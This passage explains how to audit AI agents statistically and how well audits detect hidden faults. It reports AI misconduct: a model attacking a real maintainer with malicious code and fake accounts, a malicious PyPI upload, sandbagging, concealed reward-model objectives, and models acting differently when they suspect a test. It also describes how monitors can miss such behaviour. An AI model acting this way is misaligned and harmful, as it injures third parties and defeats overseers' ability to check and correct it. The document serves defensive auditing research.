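The interval widens by a factor of the square root of 2.8, to ±3.2 points, because the 500 requests carry only as much information as 179 independent ones. Collecting more requests from the same 50 customers would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave an interval of ±2.7 points. Taking one request from each of 500 customers would return the interval to ±1.9 points.

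Auditors rarely know the correlation in advance, but they can get the interval from the data with a *clustered bootstrap*. They draw 50 customers at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keep all ten requests from each, and calculate the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval.

A different calculation applies when the audit finds no failures. Suppose the agent never pays a refund into a stranger's account in 500 independent requests. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1 - r)^{500}$. This drops to 5% when $r$ is about 0.6%, so the auditor can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. (This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.) A shop with 100,000 requests a year could still make about 600 such payments. The limit is higher when requests are correlated. If each customer's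 ten requests always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 50 independent trials, and the limit would be about 6%.

### Right once and right every time

A single run per request can't show whether the agent would make the same decision again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, measured how much this matters on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test's 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. Eighteen models each answered every question six times.

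If a model answers a question correctly $c$ times out of six, the chance that four of its answers, picked at random, are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Each question scores 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 if fewer are. A family's score is the product of the scores for its four questions. A model that gets one of the 24 answers wrong therefore has an accuracy of 95.8% and a family score of 33%.

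The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. This stricter measure also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the family score.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have produced a family score of $0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$. The actual score was higher because the errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from questions with mixed results. Having the refund agent answer twice, as in the remedy that Kalai and colleagues tried, would therefore catch many inconsistent mistakes but none that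 the agent makes every time.

The variants exposed failures that repetition alone would have missed. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three questions. An auditor who had tested only those three would have reported almost no problem.

These scores probably exaggerate how unreliable models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a few earlier models had got wrong. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person answered a question only once, so the study can't show how consistent people are.

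An auditor should choose the measure that fits the claim. The refund developer claims that 95% of decisions are correct, so average accuracy over repeated runs is enough. To test a claim that the agent treats identical requests the same way, the auditor would need something like the family score.

Repeated runs also can't replace new cases. Suppose the auditor runs each of the 500 requests five times, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.8. The variance factor is $1 + 4 \times 0.8 = 4.2$, so the 2,500 decisions give about as much information as 595 independent ones, and the interval shrinks only from ±1.9 to about ±1.75. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

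### Wording, settings and judges

To test the effect of wording, the auditor should reword the same requests instead of drawing new ones. Suppose 500 customers each send one request, and the agent gets 475 right in the original wording and 460 right in the new one. It is right on both versions of 455 requests, on only the original version of 20, and on only the reworded version of five. The drop is 3.0 points, and the 25 requests that changed determine its standard error:

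$$\frac{\sqrt{25 - (20-5)^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.99 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the drop runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With two separate samples of 500, the same scores would have given an interval from −0.05 to 6.05 points, which includes zero.

How much wording matters depends on the model and the question. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests language models as stand-ins for people answering surveys. When the answer options to a question about interest in politics were reversed, the share of people choosing a particular answer fell by 4.4 points. It fell by 10.6 points for a Mistral model and 0.3 points for an OpenAI model. On a set of reworded questions about values, eight of the nine models answered consistently every time, while people did so about 85% of the time.

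The results for the ninth model, Scout, show why an audit needs to reword questions as well as repeat them. Scout gave the same answer about 93% of the time when asked the same question again, but gave contradictory answers to about 21% of pairs of opposite statements about personality. UK AISI has also found that users' phrasing affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

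Settings can matter even more than wording. When Kelly and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low reasoning effort to its highest setting, its family score rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. The same kind of change altered Gemini 4 Neon's score by only one point. UK AISI also found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability. The auditor therefore needs to test the agent with the settings the shop will use and name them in the report.

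The choice of judge matters less when answers are short and factual. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the answers, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review those marked wrong. Claude flagged only 3% of these as possibly correct. It didn't review the answers marked correct, so this check couldn't reveal false passes.

Two judges, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, differed more when they had to describe the failures. They assigned the same cause to 84% of them and agreed closely on the share caused by misreading a picture (73% and 72%), but Claude Fable 5.2 counted 40% as near misses and Gemini 4 Carbon counted 32%. An auditor could safely use these labels to report that most failures came from misreading a picture, but would need to report the share of near misses as a range.

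### What a robustness checklist covers

The 44 requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues compiled for robustness audits make a useful checklist for planning these variations. Several apply directly to the refund agent:

- The auditor should define the changes in conditions that the audit covers and justify any exclusions.
- The test data should cover the relevant groups of people, edge cases and operating conditions.
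- If one method of probing the model is not enough, the auditor should add others.
- The auditor should trace selected failures through the data, the model and the surrounding software.
- Someone should repeat the assessment when the data, users, model or conditions of use change.
- The auditor should identify outside models and services that the system depends on, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

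Two practitioners suggested the item about outside services in their survey answers, so the other respondents never rated it. It is especially relevant to a business that rents its model, because the provider might update the model after the audit.

None of the 44 requirements specifically addresses repeated runs, sampling error, the choice of scorer or evaluation awareness. The requirement to repeat the assessment concerns changes over time, not whether the agent gives the same answer twice in a row. These omissions would matter less for an image classifier, the example that Owotogbe and colleagues use to explain a robustness claim. A classifier normally gives the same output for the same picture, its output is easy to score, and it doesn't reason about whether the picture is part of a test. An auditor of a language-model agent should add requirements covering all four.

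### When the model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so an audit would underestimate harmful behaviour. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately perform badly on it (sandbagging). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from *simulation awareness*, the recognition that the surroundings are not real. Simulation awareness could make an audit overestimate harmful behaviour, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would around real people.

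Auditors can look for either kind of awareness in the model's written reasoning, or ask the model afterwards what it thought was happening. These methods can give very different figures. In cybersecurity scenarios that UK AISI built, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but identified an alignment test 45% of the time when researchers asked it about the purpose of the exercise. The true rate may differ from both figures, because a question may prompt an idea the model would not otherwise have had, and the written reasoning may omit something that influenced the model.

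A third method is to change the evidence given to the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers can also use interpretability tools to look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. Anthropic uses one tool that translates this activity into text, but warns that it can produce false explanations.

Models differ widely in how often they suspect that a scenario is artificial. In the UK AISI scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was correct because another model was generating them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models each did so in fewer than 10%. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Claude Mythos 5 did.

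Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal use. So if a model's output describes its surroundings as fake, that doesn't prove the model would behave differently in real ones.

Auditors have several partial remedies. They can make the test more realistic. For the refund agent, this could mean using real customer messages, with their original spelling and attachments, and the order database the agent uses at work. Auditors can also compare test results with records of real use. If the agent refuses 20% of requests in the test but 12% of similar requests in the shop's records, the test probably doesn't represent its normal behaviour. When something has gone wrong in real use, auditors can replay the event with selected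 facts changed.

Making a test realistic doesn't always prevent a model from recognizing it as a test, so auditors should disclose when that recognition may have affected a result. UK AISI did this when it tested whether recent Claude models would sabotage safety research. Two of the models refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models had, but the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized the evaluation.

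### The July incident and its replay

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

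During the incident, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have attacked because it lacked clear information that they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation with a replay. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary, with simulated responses and no internet access.

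The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. If those runs are independent, the zero-failure calculation puts the true rate for that scenario above about 89%. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the scope of the task once there were about four clarifications. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

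The replay rules out missing information as a full explanation. It also shows that an auditor can't predict how a model will act just by asking it whether the action would be wrong. The wording of the question affected this finding. When the researchers asked whether a real person would come to harm, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three.

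All of these runs replay one moment from one incident, so more runs would not show how the model behaves elsewhere. The researchers therefore ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios, several times each, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
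| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The zero attack rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 should be interpreted cautiously. If GPT-5.5's 500 runs were independent, its true rate would be below 0.6%. But they were five runs of each of 100 scenarios, and if runs of the same scenario always ended the same way, the limit would be 3%. GPT-5.5 also mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, so it might attack more often where attacking was easier. Claude Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but newer Claude models were also much more aware that they were being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from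 that awareness.

One objection is that the replay and the scenarios were simulations, so attacks in them harmed nobody. This objection is serious for GPT-6 Astra, so the researchers left that model out of their main replay results. Claude Mythos 5, however, rarely stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it had already attacked a real person. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated.

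### When evidence of reality changes what a model states but not what it does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. These incidents were separate from the one at UK AISI. The company's conclusions changed as it varied its methods. In July it had written that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now considers that claim too strong, because it rested only on what the models wrote about their beliefs. The company's first search for incidents, of about 141,000 records, found three but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. A broader search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

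Claude Mythos 5 once uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but did not do so during the task.

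Anthropic then edited the record at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload. When signs that the system was real were added, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, whether or not the signs were present. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route.

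This seems to conflict with the UK AISI replay, where even explicit statements failed. The position of the statement may explain part of the difference, since UK AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work, whereas Anthropic put its statement in the latest result. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope made the model stop 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The incidents also differed, so this explanation is a guess. Still, an auditor who tests whether an agent follows an instruction should vary where the instruction appears.

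Other models responded to different facts. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (69% of runs before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. An audit that varied only the evidence that the company was real would have missed the effect of telling the model it lacked permission.

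Anthropic and UK AISI each built new simulated tests, and their results agree only in part. Anthropic used a challenge with no solution inside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In UK AISI's scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 delivered malicious code 60% of the time, Claude Opus 5 did so 1% of the time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 0.3% of the time. The finding that Claude Mythos 5 was worse than its successors therefore holds across two auditors and two kinds of test, but the successors' rates differ between the tests, perhaps because the tests counted different actions and offered different opportunities.

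Anthropic trusts its judge models more for comparisons between conditions than for absolute rates, because a judge's errors are likely to affect both conditions. But a judge can also be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave some signs of being simulated and others of being real, and that had no permitted solution. It has since added one.

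### When to call a result robust

No auditor can vary everything, so "robust" should always come with a list of the variations that the auditor tried. The following rule sets a minimum:

1. Calculate an interval that allows for correlated cases in every audit.
2. Vary every choice that the auditor made arbitrarily and that could affect the result. This usually includes the wording, the run and the judge model, and also the person who interpreted the failures if the claim depends on their interpretation.
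3. Vary every condition that the claim covers, such as the time of year.
4. If a model might change the behaviour in question when it suspects a test, measure its awareness in at least two ways and compare the results with real use or a replay.

Before starting, the auditor should write down which variations to test and what would count as a different conclusion. The result is robust to those variations if the conclusion stays the same under each one. For example, a drop in score from 97% to 96% does not affect a claim of at least 95% if the intervals around both scores stay above 95%.

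Some variations of the test will appear to change the result by chance. If an auditor tries seven independent variations that make no real difference, testing each at the 95% level, the chance that at least one appears to change the result is about 30%. The auditor should therefore repeat any such variation on fresh cases and report both attempts.

If the failure persists, the auditor shouldn't report only an average across the versions of the test. In the rewording example, the agent scored 95% on the original requests and 92% on the reworded ones, and the average of 93.5% wouldn't show the difference. The report should give both scores, the drop of 3.0 points with its interval, and some of the 20 requests that the agent got right only in the original wording.

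Next, the auditor needs to find out whether the agent or the test is at fault. The test is at fault if the rewording changed any facts or the judge marked equivalent decisions differently, and the auditor should then correct it and run it again. If neither happened, the agent is at fault, and the report should state that the evidence does not support the 95% claim for reworded requests. If the cause remains unclear, the claim is unresolved.

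The report should list any variation the auditor couldn't try as a limit on the conclusion. For Claude Opus 5.5, a fair summary would be that it delivered no malicious code in 300 simulated runs of 100 scenarios, and that nobody knows whether it would behave the same way in a situation it took to be real.

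## Measuring whether the auditor finds faults that are known to be there

If the auditor varies the test in all these ways and finds no fault in the refund agent, either the agent has no faults or the auditor missed some. The report would read the same in both cases. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a post about audits at Anthropic, describes this uncertainty as a major challenge in auditing.

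To interpret the report, the shop's managers need to know the auditor's *detection rate*, the share of faulty systems in which the audit finds the fault, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound systems in which the audit reports a fault. Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting faults, as in Hubinger's auditing game, and the false-alarm rate by including sound systems among the test cases.

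### What a clean report is worth

Imagine 1,000 refund agents, of which 200 have a serious fault. The auditor detects 58% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound agents. That means 116 faulty agents get a bad report and 84 get a clean one, while 40 sound agents get a bad report and 760 get a clean one. With $p$ for the prior chance of a fault, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the chance of a fault after a clean report is

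$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)} = \frac{0.084}{0.084 + 0.760} \approx 10\%$$

The clean report has only halved the chance, as the managers should see it, that the agent is faulty, from 20% to 10%. After a reported fault, that chance is 116 out of 156, or 74%.

The 58% detection rate is the best result from AuditBench, the collection of test models mentioned earlier. The 20% prior and the 5% false-alarm rate are assumptions. The next table keeps the prior at 20% and changes the detection and false-alarm rates. Its detection rates of 22.3% and 35.5% also come from AuditBench.

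| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after a reported fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.3% | 5% | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| 35.5% | 5% | 14.5% | 64.0% |
| 58.0% | 5% | 10.0% | 74.4% |
| 58.0% | 30% | 13.0% | 32.6% |

The value of a clean report depends mostly on the detection rate, and the value of a reported fault depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. For a clean report to bring the chance of a fault down to 1%, the auditor would have to detect about 96% of faults. The chance after a clean report also depends on the prior. A manager who initially puts the chance that the agent is faulty at 50% should still put it at 31% after a clean report from the auditor in the third row.

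This arithmetic assumes that an auditor who misses the fault reports nothing. AuditBench's agent always ends with a list of predictions, so when it fails, it names the wrong faults. A real auditor could do the same, and the shop would then spend time repairing something that wasn't broken.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted an objective in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that involved *reward models*, AI systems that imitate human judges by scoring a model's answers during training. They used invented documents to teach Haiku that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to satisfy 47 of them. It also satisfied the other five without being trained to, which suggests that it had learned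 a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. They had about three days to explain one odd behaviour (ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself) and list any others with the same cause. A report counted as correct if it traced the behaviour to the model's beliefs about reward models and listed over 90% of the 52 preferences.

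| Team | Access | How the team found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Searched the model's internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Combined internal features with interrogation | 31 |
| 3 | As above, but without the feature-finding tool | Got the model to mention reward models, then searched the data for such terms | 10 |
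| 4 | Sending inputs and reading outputs only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

The feature-finding tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts, called features, that people can often interpret. One researcher in Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features led the researcher to the invented documents, which revealed the answer.

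Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but without the training data it couldn't rule out simpler explanations, such as separate training for each quirk. The task was possible with Team 4's access, because the model would describe the preferences in detail to anyone who knew to ask about the invented study that listed them.

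Three successes out of four should not be treated as a detection rate of 75%. All four teams investigated the same fault, so the result is weak evidence of how often an auditor would find other faults. The organisers had also planned a single team with access to the sparse autoencoder, but split it in two after one member found the answer in 90 minutes. Without the split, the result would have been two out of three. The game also included no sound model, so it provides no false-alarm rate.

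The game suggests that access to training data matters a great deal, though the data were unusually helpful. About one in 10,000 documents in the main collection discussed the preferences, and those documents stated the answer more or less openly. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, using Team 1's sentence, would have turned up the same documents. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the experiment, advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

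A copy of the fault in another model was harder to detect. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used the same documents and a somewhat different training method to plant the objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two simple techniques had revealed information about the preferences in the original model: having it write the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of samples) and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant (11.4%). Both revealed almost nothing in the copy. One internal feature did become active when the copy acted on the preferences, but the study didn't include an auditing game, so nobody knows whether a team would have noticed it.

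### AuditBench's 14 behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditors on many faults instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain situations. One model, for example, gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

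The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and most versions of the experiment give it one more tool. The agent can start afresh each time, unlike human auditors, who can't repeat a game once they know the answer. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

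With chat alone, the agent identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model writes up to 100 fragments of text, the audited model continues them outside the usual chat format, and the agent receives the results. When the agent had to write the fragments itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The worst tool, *honesty steering*, which adjusts the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

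Success rates varied widely around these averages. On models trained with invented documents and the weaker method of preventing confessions, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger method, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average across all tools was 22.2%. Under the earlier assumptions about the prior and false alarms, a clean report would leave a 3% chance of a fault at the 86.6% success rate and a 17% chance at the 22.2% rate. An auditor who doesn't know how a fault arose can't tell which figure to use.

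The 896 audits also cover only 14 behaviours. If every audit of a given behaviour ended the same way, the 95% interval around the 58.0% would extend 26 points in each direction. The true interval is narrower, but much wider than it would be for 896 independent audits.

The faults the agent found depended on its tools. With chat alone, it identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read reports from Petri, a program that automatically puts models through test scenarios, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 audits and the habit of agreeing in 41. An auditor who keeps missing the same fault therefore has more to gain from changing tools than from repeating the audit. But each extra audit increases the chance of a false alarm. Two independent audits, each with a false-alarm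 rate of 5%, would together flag almost 10% of sound systems.

### Why correct evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without the agent. Some tools produced good evidence about the planted behaviour but didn't help the agent identify it. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations.

The agent sometimes barely used the tool. In two thirds of the audits where it could make the model continue a piece of text, it never did. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

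Other tools distracted the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. With the Petri reports, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those audits, it tested ideas from the reports that it almost never considered otherwise, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself.

The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri reports described this behavior, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

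Claude Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong model, and a better one might use the tools more effectively. But an auditor shouldn't report a tool's success rate on its own as the audit's detection rate. The managers need to know how often the whole audit, including the person or agent who interprets the output, reaches the right finding.

### Underperforming models and weak ones

A low score in an audit of a system's abilities could mean that the model is weak or that it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could tell the difference. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. Several of the five had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, so that auditors couldn't identify a sandbagging model just because it behaved oddly. A second team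 estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging.

In the first phase, the auditing team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, which was one of the two sandbagging models. It judged the other, Cedar, to be the only model fit for release, and gave each of the three sound models a probability of sandbagging above 90%. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities, because to win it had to assign at least 90% to a sandbagging model. A proper scoring rule would have removed that incentive.

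One of the false alarms came from the auditors' expectations. For comparison, they had a model they knew was sound, and one of the five models was a copy of it, padded to look larger. They expected more from a larger model, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed.

The human auditors also had a tool-to-agent gap. A *deception probe*, which looks for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, gave consistently high readings for Cedar. But double negatives also triggered it, and the auditors did not trust it enough to rely on it. Prompting misled them more. When they tried a range of instructions, including Bible verses, some of the sound models improved as much as the underperforming ones.

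In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained every model except the padded copy on a single correct answer to a test question, then measured the model's score again. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its probability that Cedar was underperforming from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one of the sound models. But it lowered its probability for the other underperforming model to 49%, because it ran out of time to train that model on the one test where it held back. Two of the team's five final verdicts were correct.

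Later analysis showed that this training would also have recovered the second model's hidden ability, but would have raised its score by about 35 points when the model had been hiding only 13. Training also raised one sound model's score on science questions by 10 points. A rise in score therefore shows that a model can do better, but not that it was holding back. If the audit is about what the system can do, the auditor can report the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove this way than the planted kind was.

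### How many sound systems have auditors tried?

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test mentioned earlier, which Anthropic ran in January 2026 with three saboteurs and two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts across the five models, and one researcher had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

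The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, but the agent left it out when summarising thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. These saboteurs didn't try to hide, so the result doesn't apply to subtler faults.

| Test | Faulty models detected | Sound models flagged |
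|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective game | One model, found by 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% of audits | None included |
| Sandbagging, trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, final game, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, final game, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Overt sabotage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The trial game in the table was a practice round with simpler models, and its sound models had no distracting quirks. The false-alarm rate evidently depends on which sound models the organisers choose. Treutlein and colleagues similarly note that their benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, and that with better-behaved models for comparison, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify every saboteur.

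None of these tests gives a usable false-alarm rate. An auditor that raises no false alarms on two sound models could still have a true rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the auditor would need to clear all of 59 sound models. Taylor and colleagues state that their ten models and single auditing team can't support numerical estimates.

### Testing the refund agent's auditor

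The shop could commission its own test before relying on a clean report:

1. Someone other than the auditor makes 40 copies of the refund agent and plants one fault in each of 20 of them. The faults should be of the kinds that the shop worries about, such as giving in to legal threats.
2. That person confirms that each planted fault affects the agent's decisions, and checks all the copies for accidental faults.
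3. Some of the sound copies get harmless quirks, such as an unusually formal tone.
4. The auditor investigates all 40 with the time and tools of the real audit, without knowing how many are faulty, and may report that a copy has no fault.
5. A marker compares the findings with the key, using criteria written in advance.

Suppose the auditor identifies 12 of the 20 planted faults, reports nothing for the other eight faulty copies, and raises a false alarm on two of the 20 sound copies. With a prior of 20%, the chance of a fault is 10% after a clean report and 60% after a reported fault. But the test is so small that the detection rate could be from 36% to 81%, and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 32%. Varying the detection rate over its range puts the chance of a fault after a clean report between 5% and 15%. The uncertainty in the false-alarm rate matters more, because it puts the chance of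 a fault after a reported one between 32% and 92%. The managers should therefore ask for a demonstration of any reported fault before acting on it.

### The dispute over planted faults

These calculations assume that auditors detect natural faults about as often as planted ones. Researchers disagree about how far planted faults can serve as a guide. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that alignment auditing needs an agreed measure of progress, as other areas of machine learning have. Designers of learning algorithms, for example, can compare the rewards their models earn in standard environments. Auditing researchers tend to evaluate each technique in its own way, which makes it hard to tell which work best. Marks proposes that they build tools to raise an auditing agent's success rate on a standard collection of test models. AuditBench, which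 he helped to write, follows this plan.

The researcher Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. He argued that physicists after Galileo would have missed most later discoveries if they had concentrated on improving a number, because they wouldn't have known which number to improve. He thinks a bad measure is worse than none, and wants new researchers to try to understand misalignment instead of optimising a measure someone else designed.

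Marks agreed that bad measures do harm, but replied that Ngo had not shown what was wrong with this one. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight is real. An auditor can accept much of Ngo's argument and still need the numbers, because Ngo is concerned with what researchers should work on. The shop's managers have to decide whether to believe a particular report, and a measured detection rate helps them decide even if it's a poor guide for science.

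Other objections are more directly relevant to the managers' decision. Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test models would differ from the most dangerous future systems. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can learn a lot by provoking them and watching what they do, but he doesn't expect this to work on those future systems. Another commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* wrote that even an audit that found the planted fault every time would not convince them that a new model was aligned. Marks himself wrote that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence about auditing came from planted faults, because researchers might develop techniques that work only on those.

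The experiments partly support this worry. Planted faults can be too easy to find because the training often leaves traces, such as the documents that gave the answer away in the hidden-objective game. They can also be too hard to find because researchers often train the models not to reveal them, and natural faults may not come with such training. AuditBench's best tool worked well on behaviours planted with documents and much less well on the same behaviours planted with conversations. If detection rates don't carry over from one way of planting faults to another, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to natural faults.

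The researcher Fabien Roger expects most techniques to succeed on a given test model either almost always or almost never, so he cares more about building test models that defeat current techniques than about raising a success rate from 50% to 60%. AuditBench has examples of such extreme results. For one group of models, the agent identified a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tool. Good test models take a lot of work to build, though. Marks estimated that the model in the hidden-objective game took eight to twelve months of one person's work, and that he could now make a similar one in one and a half to three months.

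Until there is better evidence, a poor result on planted faults should count for more than a good one. An auditor who misses faults that left obvious traces will probably miss subtler ones, but one who finds them may still do badly on faults that arose in another way.

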